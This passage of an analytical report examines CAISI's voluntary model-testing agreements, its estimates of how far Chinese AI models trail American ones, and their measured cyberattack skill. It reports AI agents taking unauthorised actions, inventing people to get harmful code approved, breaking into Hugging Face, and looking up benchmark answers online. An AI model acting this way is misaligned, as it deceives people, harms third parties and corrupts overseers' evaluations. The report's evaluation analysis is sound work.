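Money probably explains part of the difference. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, put UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ because AP counted only the $10 million that Congress provides each year, while Transformer counted $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

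System cards are a poor measure of what CAISI achieves, because developers decide what goes into them and CAISI gives developers its results in confidence. The British AI Security Institute says its work with developers has two purposes, to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help companies secure their systems. A classified briefing to the NSA would serve the first purpose but would not appear in a system card. More than two years after the first agreements, most of the detailed public evidence that they have made American models safer consists of one repaired product and a shared role in improving Anthropic's filters.

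### Should access stay voluntary?

The ChatGPT Agent case is evidence that the voluntary system can be fast. OpenAI acted within a day, and the government did not have to draft an order or hear an appeal. Voluntary testing can also move to new subjects quickly, and NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements with that flexibility in mind. A statute written in 2024 might well have listed cyber and biological tests but omitted attacks on agents, which OpenAI still called a new domain in September 2025.

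Companies may also share more with a tester that cannot fine them. Anthropic gave the government a record of its own known weaknesses, which few companies would volunteer to an office with that power. The office of Senator Budd, a Republican who wants CAISI's research published, called CAISI's experts a "trusted resource" for American developers.

AP compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards. The comparison isn't exact, because anyone can buy a car, but CAISI can't buy an unreleased model or one whose developer has removed the safeguards that make it refuse some requests.

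This argument shows that CAISI needs access to such models, but it leaves open whether access should be voluntary, because a law could require developers to hand them over. The daily contact between engineers and testers that Anthropic describes would be harder to require by law, and the company thinks such sustained work is what uncovers complex weaknesses.

The main objection to voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse. In Britain, where access is also voluntary, Anthropic recently declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, all but two of them involving Mythos 5. One agent invented people to win approval for harmful code it had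 submitted to a public software project, but a human rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations, so it may have had a safety reason for refusing, but Ticong treated the reason as an open question.

Defenders of voluntary access can point to the pressure on companies that refuse, but that pressure works only if somebody finds out. One refusal caused concern inside the British government and soon reached the newspapers. NIST's May 2026 announcement did not list the models that CAISI had evaluated, so outsiders would not notice if one were missing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A public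 list of the models that each company had submitted, with dates and no results, would make refusals visible with little risk to security.

A developer that grants access can still ignore what CAISI finds. In every published example, the company fixed the problem, but the companies chose which examples to publish, and outsiders don't know how many problems they left unfixed. By contrast, agreements with CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for national-security risks, must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author negotiated CFIUS agreements, applies this standard to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed in September 2026. CAISI's agreements would do better than the accord on effectiveness,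 because they have led to repairs, but they would fail on enforcement. CAISI can presumably check a repair by repeating its attack. The CFIUS process also weakens the claim that compulsion rules out cooperation, because its staff negotiate the terms with each company and the resulting agreement is legally enforceable.

Trust is a weaker argument for the voluntary system than it was in 2024, because it depends on who receives the results. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an October 2026 report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. AP found critics who feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. A developer might instead worry about harsh treatment. In 2026 the Commerce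 Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline. CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, but a company that sees a ban follow a test may still share less next time.

Political pressure can also widen voluntary access. In November 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI promised "deep access" to four private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, these firms may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which is more than NIST has said CAISI receives. Public reports are due to follow. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and could presumably choose others.

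Congress has considered firmer arrangements. Transformer reported that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but leave most of the office's work unchanged. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license independent auditors and would require frontier developers to have one, though developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

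## How far behind US models does CAISI place Chinese ones?

Lutnick told CAISI to compare American and adversary systems, and since May 2026 CAISI has reported the gap in months. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model released six months earlier. Other analysts estimate a gap of three or four months for models from the same Chinese developers. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests and how each analyst converts scores into time.

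### The 2025 reports

CAISI's first report, in September 2025, did not give the lag in months. According to NIST, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The table shows the percentage of non-cyber tasks each model solved, taken from CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking three months later. In the table, gpt-oss is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

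| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
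| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |

"Far behind" describes the software results better than the knowledge results. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 percentage points, solving 22% more tasks. On MMLU-Pro, it led by about one point. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics contests and, narrowly, on GPQA. The "best U.S. model" in NIST's summary varies by row, which slightly favors the US side because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

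Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. CAISI named mathematics as one of the domains where the improvement was particularly modest, even though mathematics shows the largest gains in the table, at about 7 points on each contest. The gain was 4.5 points on GPQA and under 2 on everything else. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025, but that test has only 58 problems and the lead is less than one problem. CAISI credited the model with advancing the open-weight frontier, and its SWE-Bench score was nearly 14 points above that of gpt-oss.

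### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five domains. It dropped the two general-knowledge tests from the results table and added harder ones. FrontierScience consists of science olympiad and research-style problems. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a "semi-private" version that only a few outside parties may have seen. In PortBench, CAISI's own benchmark, the model receives a working command-line program and has to rebuild it in another programming language. Its score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

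Two months later, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the same tests except ARC-AGI-2. The next table combines the non-cyber results from both reports, rounded to whole percentages. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PortBench (held out) | 78 | 80 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
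| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | – | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 90 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 83 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 93 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | 99 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. The gap is 6 points on GPQA and 3 or less on the three mathematics contests. Overall, CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

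GLM-5.2's overall score matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This put it six months behind, compared with eight for V4 Pro, which came out eight weeks earlier. The table offers little evidence that Chinese models caught up by two months in that time. On the seven non-cyber tests that both models took, their scores were never more than about 2 points apart, and every difference is within the noise. GLM-5.2 was stronger at cyber tasks, which count towards the overall score. CAISI had also changed the tests. The fit for GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the two non-cyber tests on which V4 Pro had done worst relative to GPT-5.5, so some of the drop from eight months to six may come from the change in tests.

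### How CAISI combines the tests into one score

A simple average of these percentages would be misleading, because the tests differ in difficulty and not every model has taken all of them. CAISI instead uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

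p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates both abilities and difficulties by having a computer find the values that best fit a grid of results (16 benchmarks and 35 models for the V4 report). A model that solves half of a hard test gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves half of an easy test. Two models that took different tests can be compared if enough other models took both tests.

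The formula depends only on the difference between θ and δ, so the zero point is arbitrary. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale like Elo, the chess rating system, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9.

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds are 1/14, or a chance of about 7%. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro's odds are 9/14, or a 39% chance. CAISI gives a 95% interval of ±28 points for each score. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the odds is about 11 to 18.

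No benchmark's average scores show a gap that large. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro solves 74% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 81%. GPT-5.5 could still have 14 times the odds of solving each task if the benchmark mixes very easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. For example, if GPT-5.5 solved 99% of one half of a benchmark and 1% of the other half, it would average 50%. With a fourteenth of those odds, V4 Pro would solve 88% of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, for an average of 44%. The averages would differ by only 6 points, although the gap in the odds would be the same on every task. Small differences on a public benchmark are therefore weak evidence that two models are close.

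For the V4 report, CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and weighted benchmarks equally within each domain. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in the results table, therefore counted for up to a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics contests counted for a fifteenth. A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the outcome is uncertain. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This product is 0.25 when the chance is even and 0.038 when it is 96%. The best models solve nearly all the mathematics problems, so those contests barely separate them, whatever their weight.

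### One scale for every skill

The method's most questionable assumption is that each model has a single ability covering everything from olympiad chemistry to rebuilding software. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks: FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. But Opus 4.6 scored 999 overall, about 200 points higher, because it was well ahead on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. The overall scores would mislead someone choosing a model for olympiad problems.

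CAISI says it chose this version of IRT, which has one parameter per task, for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but it has not published figures for that performance. A common alternative gives each task a second parameter for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so that a badly written task counts for less. Another gives each model a separate ability in each domain. CAISI did this in part for GLM-5.2 by fitting a separate cyber scale, which placed the model level with Opus 4.6, then four months old. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind in cyber, compared with six months overall.

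A smaller puzzle is that the formula assumes an answer is either right or wrong, but a model on PortBench can pass some hidden test cases and fail others. CAISI has not explained how it fits these partial scores into the formula.

### From points to months

Once every model has a score, CAISI can look for an American model that scored about the same as the Chinese one and count the months between their releases. For V4 Pro and GPT-5, the gap is 8.5 months, which CAISI rounds to about eight.

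Sampling error has little effect on this figure. GPT-5.5 came out a day before V4 Pro, so if GPT-5 was at about 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in 8.5 months, or 54 a month. V4 Pro's margin of ±28 points equals about two weeks of progress at that rate. But progress was uneven, with about 200 points gained in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and 260 in the eleven weeks from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. When progress is slow, a small difference in score changes the lag by much more than two weeks.

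CAISI also fits a straight line to each country's successive leading models, and it bases its statement that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months on these lines. According to its GLM-5.2 report, a model counts as frontier if it has a higher ability than every earlier model from its country, and the lines start with OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering.

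The Chinese line is fitted to few points. By May 2026, CAISI had published benchmark scores for only five Chinese models, though the chart may include others. The GLM-5.2 report draws a 95% band around each line that is meant to contain every straight line consistent with the data. With five points, such a band extends about 4.4 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.5 with many points. A line fitted to so few models is weak evidence about whether the gap is growing.

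Selecting record-breakers also introduces a bias, because a model is more likely to set a record when its score is lucky. A country with more models in the sample gets more chances at a lucky record. The sample probably contains more American models, so the bias would lengthen the estimated lag slightly.

### Why is the gap widest on held-out tests?

PortBench is a benchmark that CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on its answers. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 score close to the American models on public tests but far behind them on PortBench. The usual explanation is contamination, in which questions and solutions from a public benchmark end up in the training data and inflate the model's score. CAISI used this contrast to dispute Z.ai's placement of GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6.

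One comparison in CAISI's table counts against this explanation. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, while V4 Pro scored 74% and 44%. If contamination had inflated the Chinese model's public score, it should have fallen further than an American model with a similar public score, but it fell slightly less. Both models may be contaminated to a similar degree, or PortBench may be a harder test that spreads models out more, while SWE-Bench Verified bunches them near the top. A comparison with one small American model can't settle the matter, but it does mean that a drop from a public test to a private one isn't proof of cheating, or even of careless filtering.

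Developers also choose which results to publish, which can make a model look better than it is even without contamination. V4 Pro looks level with leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report but clearly worse on some that DeepSeek left out, including ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. CAISI could be accused of selecting tests too, but it says it committed to its whole suite beforehand and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results".

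That commitment rules out dropping a test because a Chinese model did well on it. It doesn't make the suite neutral, since an evaluator can unintentionally design a test around the strengths of the models it knows best. CAISI also did not say when it made the commitment or publish the list in advance. Only CAISI can run PortBench, so a sceptic can say that American models do best on tests that only the American government can check. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report described it in only two sentences.

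ARC-AGI-2 is the best evidence against the sceptic's view, because an outside foundation wrote it. If the scores are converted to odds, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by a factor of 4.5 on PortBench and 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2, so the gap is nearly the same on two tests of very different skills from different organisations. But neither test is completely secret. CAISI sends its questions to the American models through cloud services, so an American company has at least some opportunity to see them.

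### Did the Chinese models run out of tokens?

PortBench is also an agent test with a token limit, so the gap may partly reflect how efficiently a model uses tokens. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task, twice the limit on SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI's formula counts an agent's total input at only 2%, but that term dominates long runs. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens per turn and reads 3,000 new ones, so the conversation grows by 5,000 tokens each turn. After *n* turns, the output adds 2,000*n* to the count and the new input, weighted at 23%, adds 690*n*. The total input is about 2,500*n*² tokens, which adds 50*n*². The agent reaches the budget of 500,000 after about 76 turns and would reach a budget of 1 million after about 117, so doubling the budget allows only about 50% more turns.

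A shared token budget penalises wordy models, since an agent that writes 4,000 tokens per turn instead of 2,000 gets about 90 turns out of the larger budget. CAISI ran V4 Pro at its maximum thinking setting, which probably makes it wordier, but it ran the American models at their highest settings too. CAISI says a fair comparison requires the shared budgets and scaffold, which is right for the comparison itself. The reports don't give the number of runs that hit the limit, which would show how much the budget matters.

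Faulty installation could also lower the scores of models that CAISI runs itself. CAISI checked for this by reproducing the developers' results, but only on GPQA-Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, a mathematics contest. These short question-and-answer tests would reveal a badly loaded model, but they might miss faults in tool calling or in handling very long conversations, which PortBench depends on.

### Four months or eight?

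The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its aggregate score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

Epoch compares open models with closed ones from any country, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. That explains little of the difference, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. Epoch and CAISI also largely agree on the size of the gap. Epoch describes 8 points as similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and CAISI found almost the same gap, placing V4 Pro level with GPT-5 on the day after GPT-5.5 came out. Yet OpenAI's two models came out 8.5 months apart.

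In Epoch's table, the estimated lag depends on which US model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, from November. The lag is over eight months if K2.6 is matched to GPT-5 and five if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro. The interval around K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wide enough to include GPT-5.5's central estimate, though models that share benchmarks probably share some of the error. Epoch's four months is an average over several models, so the lag for any one model can differ.

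Matching a model to the earliest one with at least the same score always gives the shorter lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), used this rule to compare GLM-5.2 with closed models on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months, whereas CAISI had matched it to GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. The rule does not fully explain the difference, because CAISI's scores would have to change a good deal for GLM-5.2 to reach GPT-5.4.

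The most useful evidence on the remaining difference comes from *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong by a team that runs its own private benchmark, WeirdML. The team collected about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark it set a series of thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, so each counts as a gap of 4.3 months. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. When the team repeated the analysis with only Chinese open models, the results since mid-2024 were almost the same.

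So Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight are about what one would expect, since Epoch relies more on public tests and CAISI on private ones. The team says the estimate from private tests may be too long, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose installations can be slightly faulty, and because some closed developers have had access to supposedly private questions. CAISI avoids the hosting problem by using its own servers. The team also suspects, though it calls this speculation, that the gap on real work is larger still, because developers everywhere train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

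The discussion under the analysis also shows that a score gap translates only loosely into time. A reader asked where V4 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 result would fall under the threshold method. The answer was about five months behind the American models of November 2025 for the higher thresholds, and eight or nine months behind older models for the lower ones. The 33-point gap to GPT-5.5 on that test therefore reflects the frontier's rapid progress that winter as much as DeepSeek's lag. The same reader noticed that CAISI's figures for American models were about 6 points below the official ones. CAISI averages scores across tasks and the official method does not, so its ARC-AGI-2 results aren't directly comparable with the public leaderboard.

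### Is the gap growing?

CAISI's chart for V4 Pro showed US models extending their lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap, and added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The LessWrong analysis supports CAISI's finding that the gap is growing, though not its chart. It found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests. Epoch's estimate of the gap also rose, from three months to four, but a change that small could be noise.

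Both charts could also be right, because the gap in points grows when progress speeds up, even if the delay in months stays the same. A developer that stays eight months behind will trail by 264 points if the frontier gains 33 points a month, and by 824 if it gains 103, which were roughly the rates before and after Opus 4.6. The second figure is an extreme case, since the faster rate lasted only eleven weeks.

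CAISI has not published an overall score for any Chinese model since GLM-5.2, because its reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 cover only cyber. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on an outside ranking, the Artificial Analysis index, in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task that few developers are likely to have trained for.

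Later in the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 on the same index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. In June, GLM-5.2 had scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two dates, and Chinese models did worse on the tests it added, so the apparent doubling of the gap from 9 points to 18 is not a like-for-like comparison. Tom's Hardware reported that tighter American export controls and defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) might lengthen the lag from between three and six months to as much as nine.

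The Center for a New American Security's 2026 report on Chinese AI put the lag at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. That range covers nearly everyone's estimates. The think tank also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI's report on V4 Pro took one week, and its report on GLM-5.2 took about a month.

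In its Action Plan, the White House said it wanted to learn from American models what adversaries will soon have. The overall lag is a poor guide to how much warning this gives, because defenders need to know when a particular dangerous skill will arrive. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by less in cyber than overall.

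## What can Chinese models do in a cyberattack?

By July 2026, the best Chinese models could turn known browser flaws into partial attacks, and one of them had taken over a small simulated company network without human help. The strongest American models did both far more reliably. CAISI has tested hacking skill in every one of its evaluations of Chinese models, but it has changed the tests several times, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

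### Two small tests in 2025

CAISI used two hacking benchmarks in 2025, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges. These are puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a secret string in a vulnerable system or a set of files. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to use a known software flaw to cause a specified effect on a server. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, according to CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking.

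| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight, US) | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

NIST reported in its summary that the best American model solved "over 20%" more tasks, which greatly understated the gap in cyber. On each cyber test, that model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking later scored no higher than V3.1 on Cybench but 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. CAISI called the improvement modest, which is fair because its CVE-Bench logs cover only 15 tasks, so 14 points is about two tasks.

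CAISI later searched its old logs and found a few solutions that weren't genuine, including some in which the agent had looked up the answer online. All the models it named as succeeding this way on the two cyber tests were American, so cheating may have slightly widened the measured gap.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In 2026, CAISI moved to CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. For GLM-5.2 it added ExploitBench. These are the scores in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, with standard errors:

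| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 (estimated) | – |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest. The 32% score is therefore based on the assumption that the same challenges are hard for V4 Pro as for other models. In CAISI's V4 report, GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, also scored 32%.

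GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI placed it level with Opus 4.6 on its cyber scale, but Opus 4.6 had scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, almost 7 points more than GLM-5.2. That gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's judgement, but it suggests that "level" is somewhat generous. The cyber scale also includes results from Cybench and CVE-Bench.

### What ExploitBench counts

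Many cyber benchmarks count an attack as a success once the target program crashes. That is a long way from taking control of it. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, wanted to measure how far a model gets, so they divided an attack on Chrome's V8 engine into 16 milestones in five stages:

1. reaching the faulty code (2 milestones)
2. making the flaw cause visible misbehaviour, such as a crash (3)
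3. gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain damage (4)
4. getting past that barrier (5)
5. taking over the program and running the attacker's own code (2)

A program checks each milestone, so neither a person nor another model has to judge whether the attack worked.

If all 16 milestones apply to each of the 41 flaws, a model that completed only the first stage on every flaw would score 12.5%. Lee and Brumley treat this stage as a floor because the model receives the patch, which shows where the fault is. In their main test, the weakest of nine models reached the faulty code on 38 of the 41 flaws. A model that completed the first two stages every time would score 31% without gaining control of anything. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, about 9 points more than a model could get by doing little more than reading the patch.

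The benchmark tests whether a model can attack flaws that the developer has already fixed. A high score means a model could threaten people who are slow to update, but it doesn't show that the model can discover new flaws. V8 is an unusually hard target, and Google pays $10,000 for the first working attack on each of these flaws. A model that fails this benchmark may still succeed against ordinary business software.

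Lee and Brumley tested two slightly older Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. GLM 5.1 triggered 13 of the flaws and gained limited control on three. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 but did not gain even limited control on any. Neither model got past the sandbox. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about small differences. When the researchers added automatic reminders to keep going and submit work, GPT-5.5 went from 13 flaws to 22 at the third stage, and Kimi K2.6 went from none to three, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software and ran it with the reminders on, so its scores partly reflect how each model responds to them.

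### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint study a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. It combined ExploitBench with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's failure to reach the top milestone appear in the study's charts but not in its text. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported both results.

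| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Running arbitrary code is the most severe outcome, since the attacker can then make the program do anything. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts, though its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. The strongest American models succeeded about half the time, and chance can't explain that gap.

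Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the study did not name those American models. Their average of 76% is well above the 57% that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview, so the group probably includes newer models. Without the names, readers can't look up release dates to convert the gap into months.

GLM-5.2's score also changed, from 21.4% in its own report to 24% in the Kimi K3 study, and neither report explains why. The difference is about three times the standard error in the first report, so it is probably not just chance. A change in the set-up is more likely, given how much reminders alone moved the scores in Lee and Brumley's tests. The two figures shouldn't be mixed, because Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points within the Kimi K3 study but by nearly 11 if the older score is used.

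CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models. Because of how the testers had to host the model, they could run only some of the tests, and they based the estimate on ExploitBench alone, which widened the confidence interval. The interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty, because all 41 ExploitBench tasks involve one browser engine, V8, and a model might be better or worse at attacking websites or company networks.

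The Decoder suggested that the large gap could come from Kimi K3's training data. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would pick up general skills but learn little about attacks. This explanation is plausible but unproven. It also fits badly with GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be closer to the American frontier in cyber than overall, though the accusation didn't concern that model. CAISI has not published an overall score for Kimi K3, so it is unclear whether the model is unusually weak in cyber.

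### What one completed run means

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model begins with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps that ends with stealing data. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. Since its average across all ten was step 17, the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average, nearly halfway through the steps. TechInformed noted that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 usually stopped before most of the harder work.

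The completed run shows that Kimi K3 can carry out a long attack from beginning to end without a person choosing each step. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. In the test, the model was given access to the network, and the designers had deliberately built a route through it. There were no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

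The missing alarms matter especially for a model that usually fails. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. In the simulation, a failed attempt has no consequences, but in a monitored network it might alert the security team, which could then shut the attacker out. So an attacker that succeeds one time in ten is much more dangerous to a company that doesn't monitor its network than to one with a good security team. One success in ten attempts also leaves the true success rate very uncertain, anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

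The limit of 100 million tokens could push the estimate the other way, since an attacker with enough money could use more. UK AISI has found that giving agents more computing changes both their measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

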